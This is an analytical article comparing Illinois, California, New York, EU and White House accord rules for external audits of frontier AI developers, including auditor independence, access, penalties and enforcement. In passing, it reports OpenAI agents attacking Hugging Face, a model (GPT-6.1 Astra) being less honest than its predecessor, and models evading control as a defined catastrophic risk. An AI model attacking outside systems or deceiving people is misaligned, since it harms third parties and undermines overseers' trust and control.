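Three state laws address the subject. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the first parts of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Six American companies signed a voluntary agreement in September 2026, the White House Accord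 on Super Intelligence, which takes its title from President Trump's use of "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

| | Illinois | California | New York | European Union | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What must the developer state?** | Its safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new model | Much the same | Much the same | A report on each model's risks, sent to the Commission | A roadmap for its safety controls |
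| **Who checks?** | An outside auditor, yearly from 2028 | No outsider, unless the state investigates | No outsider, unless the state investigates | The Commission, and outside evaluators under a voluntary code | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| **Who picks the checker?** | The developer | – | – | The developer picks evaluators, and the Commission picks its own experts | The developer |
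| **What access does the checker get?** | All materials "reasonably necessary" | – | – | For the Commission, documents, the model and its source code | No terms announced |
| **Does the check come before release?** | Not necessarily | – | – | Usually, for the outside evaluators | Not required |
| **What can a false statement cost?** | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission | Nothing under the accord itself |

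Only the European rules normally bring in an outsider before launch, and those outsiders test the model instead of checking the developer's records.

### What the Illinois act covers

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require a yearly independent audit.

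The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total, so a company can't stay under the limit by dividing its training into stages.

The act deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Mass manipulation is not on the list, so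 an Illinois auditor would probably care about a missing manipulation test only if the developer's own framework had promised one.

From 1 January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time it launches. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report. From the same date, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework begins on 1 January 2028, as do the audits. During 2027, Illinois can therefore penalise false statements but will not have required audits to help detect them.

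The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the rules on frameworks and model reports. In the framework, the company must explain, among other things, how it sets its danger thresholds, how it reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and how it uses outside assessors. The act does not require developers to fix a test plan before testing starts. If Example AI promises such a plan in its framework, it has to keep that promise, and the auditor can compare the plan with the logs. If it promises only "appropriate evaluations", the auditor has no list of planned tests to compare with them, and skipping a test may not be a violation.

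### The auditor's qualifications, fees and access

The Illinois act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring AI specialists as contractors. The act does not create a licence for auditors or assign a public body to approve them.

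The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants know what that means for financial accounts, but there is no agreed equivalent yet for AI safety testing. The act doesn't specify whether the auditor should give limited or reasonable assurance, so one auditor might spend two weeks asking questions while another spends three months testing records.

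To limit conflicts of interest, the act bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making any payment depend on the audit's results. An auditor therefore cannot own shares in the developer or receive a bonus for a clean report. However, the developer still chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again the next year. Gujarat's old system worked in much the same way and produced many false readings, even though plants had to change auditors every three years. Illinois does not require developers to change auditors.

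It is less clear whether the act bars a firm from auditing a developer it has also advised. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator that helped design the controls it now reviews. A consulting contract might count as a "financial interest", but the act doesn't define the term. The act does require the auditor to describe in its report how it manages conflicts of interest, and to disclose any that its staff have.

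The access rules are stronger. The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. This should cover run logs and transcripts if the auditor needs them to check a published summary. But the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. Those limits are sensible for a transcript about growing a pathogen, but an auditor who can't keep copies may struggle to show a year later why it reached its conclusion, particularly if the developer's records have changed since.

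The act provides no quick way to settle disagreements between the auditor and the developer about what is reasonably necessary. The auditor's main protection is that its report must describe its methods and the nature of the information it reviewed. An auditor who asked for the job logs and didn't get them could say so in the report.

### Publication and penalties in Illinois

The audit report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the rules, and list any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance have real authority. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it.

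The words "substantially" and "material" leave the auditor a lot of discretion. If staff ran 199 of 200 tests, one auditor might call that substantial compliance and never mention the missing test, while another might call the gap material because the test was about nerve agents. A framework that lists the critical tests in advance would remove much of that discretion.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report with "appropriate redactions". The developer makes the redactions itself, and can remove text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The act lets officials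 request the report "with redactions", but another clause exempts any unredacted version they hold from freedom-of-information requests, which suggests that legislators expected them to obtain one sometimes.

The act sets a date for hiring the auditor but not for finishing the audit. A developer that released a model in January 2028 could hire its auditor that December, receive the report the following June and publish it in July 2029, a year and a half after the release.

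A large developer that makes a false statement, fails to have an audit or breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company covered by the audit rule, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected penalty for a first false statement is at most $50,000, which is tiny compared with the value of launching a major model a month earlier. The larger deterrent is probably damage to the company's reputation, and perhaps lawsuits under other laws.

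The Illinois act sets no penalties for auditors. The state doesn't license them either, so it has no licence to revoke if one signs a false report. That auditor might still lose clients or face a claim for fraud or negligence.

An exception covers false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a tester forges the log for test 27, and Example AI's head of safety relies on it when stating that the company followed its framework. The statement is false, but the exception may well protect the company. However, the exception doesn't apply to the separate duty to follow the framework. If the framework required test 27, the company could still be liable for not running it.

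The whistleblower rules make it somewhat more likely that false claims will be discovered. A developer may not punish staff who work on serious safety risks for telling the authorities that the developer has broken the act. It must also give those employees an anonymous way to report problems internally, update them every month on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. A junior tester who knows that a colleague invented a result therefore has a safer way to report it than the employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring had.

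### California and New York

Capitol News Illinois reported that the sponsors of the Illinois act modelled it on bills in California and New York. The act shares California's definition of a large developer and its ban on misleading statements.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The report must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a company can comply by stating that it used none. A false statement, or a failure to follow the framework, can cost up to $1 million per violation. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and only the attorney general can sue.

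Without an audit, the attorney general has to learn about a false statement from an employee, a journalist or a campaign group. Groups such as the Midas Project can compare published documents, but they can't see a company's private assessments.

Secondary accounts disagree about whether New York requires audits. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, writes that the Illinois audit duty has "no analog in California or New York law", and Levi and colleagues draw the same distinction. If they are right, New York's rules are close to California's, with higher penalties for repeat violations. A developer operating in all three states will in practice have to meet the Illinois standard and could use the same audit to support its statements in the other two.

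California's decisions may still matter most, because its law has been in force the longest. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. For instance, if California's attorney general accepted a one-line summary of a risk assessment, companies would probably give Illinois and New York the same summary.

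### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act states these requirements in fairly general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds detail. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the code. Those that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

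Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. If it has a good reason for delay, it can send a shorter interim report first and the full one within 15 business days. The developer can launch the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report.

The code also asks developers to have independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience with model evaluations and adequate security. There are two exceptions:

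- The developer can show that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find any.

The first exception saves effort on minor updates, but it depends on the developer's own comparison. GPT-6.1 Astra would have been a bad candidate for it because it was less honest than its predecessor. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but a developer that offered poor terms might receive no applications and then rely on it. The code partly guards against this by requiring a developer without external evaluators to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk, and to justify the exception in its report to the AI Office.

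An evaluator that spends three weeks attacking the safeguards has no particular reason to notice that staff skipped an unrelated biology test.

Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and other information from developers, and to evaluate models using its own staff or independent experts it appoints. The experts can get access through a model's programming interface or, if necessary, to its source code. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching safety duties or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for misleading the Commission, roughly a hundred times Illinois's maximum fine for a repeat violation.

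These powers come closest to what a verifier needs, because the Commission chooses its own experts and the developer can't refuse to renew their contracts. But the Commission uses the powers case by case, so a developer with nothing suspicious on file might release several models before anyone asked for its run logs.

### The White House accord

The accord is two pages long, and Trump published it on his social media site on 29 September 2026. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, and to later White House statements that list the parent company. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should set up four layers of checks:

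1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the first three and makes sure that the company resolves the problems.

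This is a sound design, the three-lines model with a board committee above it. It goes further than the Illinois act in one respect, by covering training as well as deployment. A developer that took the first layer seriously would have been better able to prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face in July.

The accord gave no dates at first. On 3 December, the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

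| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

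Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. A company also has to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor would check it against. The auditor could usefully spend that month criticising the draft standards, but it would then be reviewing controls it had helped to shape. If the board committee meets by the end of January, it will probably have no audit report to discuss.

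The description of the auditor's role has also changed. In September, the external auditor was to assess whether the controls worked. In the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitors safety continuously is doing part of the company's own work, which someone else would need to check. The change may only be loose drafting, but the contracts will have to specify which job the auditor has.

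Desai mainly criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assurance, and would gain from rules that favoured accredited assessors, but the gap is real. Under the accord, Example AI could hire a small consultancy to spend a week on one control and truthfully announce that it had an external auditor.

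The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. The accord is separate from the government's early access to new models under the June 2026 order. The order's testing framework was still unpublished when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system.

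The Illinois act could eventually give the accord some legal effect. Developers can comply with the act by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated as having substantially equivalent requirements. Those requirements must include independent audits at least as demanding as the state's own. The current accord would probably not qualify, because it doesn't regulate auditors' finances or require their reports to be published. If the companies added both provisions, they could make a reasonable case for a federal version of the accord that would replace the state audit.

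### When a safety claim misleads the public

Even a voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company advertises that it has kept it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, can act against deceptive business practices. It treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. If Example AI told business customers that an independent auditor had confirmed its testing when none had, the FTC could act against the company even without a law specific to AI.

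The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order against the company and can seek more than $50,000 for each later violation of the order. The order may also require outside assessments for many years, which could be more of a burden than a fine.

CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. The FTC has not announced a finding against either company.

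California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, and that OpenAI had told the public it strictly controlled such experiments. It still has to prove these claims. It is seeking civil penalties, an injunction and "abatement", an order to end a harmful condition. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", and has said elsewhere that it acts promptly on reported problems.

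The complaint concerns control of experiments, but a claim that "testing is complete" could lead to a similar case, depending largely on its wording. American courts often treat phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to mislead anyone. A statement that staff ran all 40 tests on build 4.0.17 by 4 March is much easier to prove false. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise Example AI against publishing the precise attestation that a verifier needs. The best answer is a law requiring that level of detail from every developer.

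A developer that relied on a thorough and independent audit has a good argument that its statement was reasonable, even if the statement later turns out to be wrong. This gives companies a selfish reason to want audits, but also a reason to want lenient ones, unless courts and regulators look at what the auditor did before giving the developer credit for hiring it.

### The argument over compulsory audits

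Supporters of the Illinois act argue that the public shouldn't have to depend on companies' goodwill. At the signing, Pritzker said Congress had been unwilling to pass similar legislation because many of its members were "captive to special interests". The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, described it as a way to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. The proposed FRONTIER Act has not become law, so for now the states are setting the rules.

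Requiring audits also keeps a careful company from falling behind competitors that skip them, and the cost is modest for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with access to test logs costs $1 million or more. The low end is about 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered.

Industry critics reply that auditors would have to make subjective judgments because there are no agreed standards. A company could pass with one auditor and fail with another on the same evidence, then face a penalty based on an auditor's opinion. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a related problem with a federal framework proposed by OpenAI. Its commentary found that the framework's most important parts, including third-party audits, depended on "unstated prerequisites".

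This objection is strong for judgments, such as whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, but weak for facts, such as whether a log exists for test 27. Illinois asks its auditors for both kinds of conclusion without separating them. It would be fairer to allow quick penalties based on the factual findings and treat the auditors' judgments as advice until there are standards for them.

Standards may also arrive sooner than the critics expect. Desai reports that the AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, an insurance company that donates to AVERI, have combined a standard examination of a company's data controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. The product is for businesses that use agents and wouldn't show whether a developer had finished its safety tests, but it suggests that accountants and AI testers can agree on a common procedure when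 customers want one. Desai also warns that expensive audits could shut out smaller companies, a problem Illinois largely avoids with its $500 million threshold.

Voluntary commitments also have defenders. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord is faster than legislation. Its signatories are due to have auditors a year before Illinois requires any, and they can change the arrangement in a week if it works badly, while a legislature might take a year to correct a mistake. Different rules in each state could also make companies spend money on paperwork that would be better spent on testing. Levi and colleagues already describe the state laws as an "emerging patchwork". The accord also states that it may eventually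 make sense to turn its measures into law, so its supporters can present it as a trial run.

Basu (2026) argues in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms amounted to telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. That may be unfair to the design, since four layers of checks are more than most developers had before, but it accurately describes enforcement. A company that misses the December deadline will face embarrassment and perhaps less goodwill from the federal government. The accord can also do little about a company that hires an auditor on time but gives it nothing useful to review.

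The accord is faster and the Illinois act has more force, and the two can work together. The six companies could use 2027 to learn which records auditors need and to publish the terms of their contracts, and Illinois could draw on that experience before its own audits begin. Illinois could also fix the act's worst weakness, which is that developers control who audits them. Each large developer must already make a small payment toward the state's costs of running the act. With an amendment, Illinois could use these payments to assign auditors itself, or at least to have a second auditor re-check a random sample of the first one's work.
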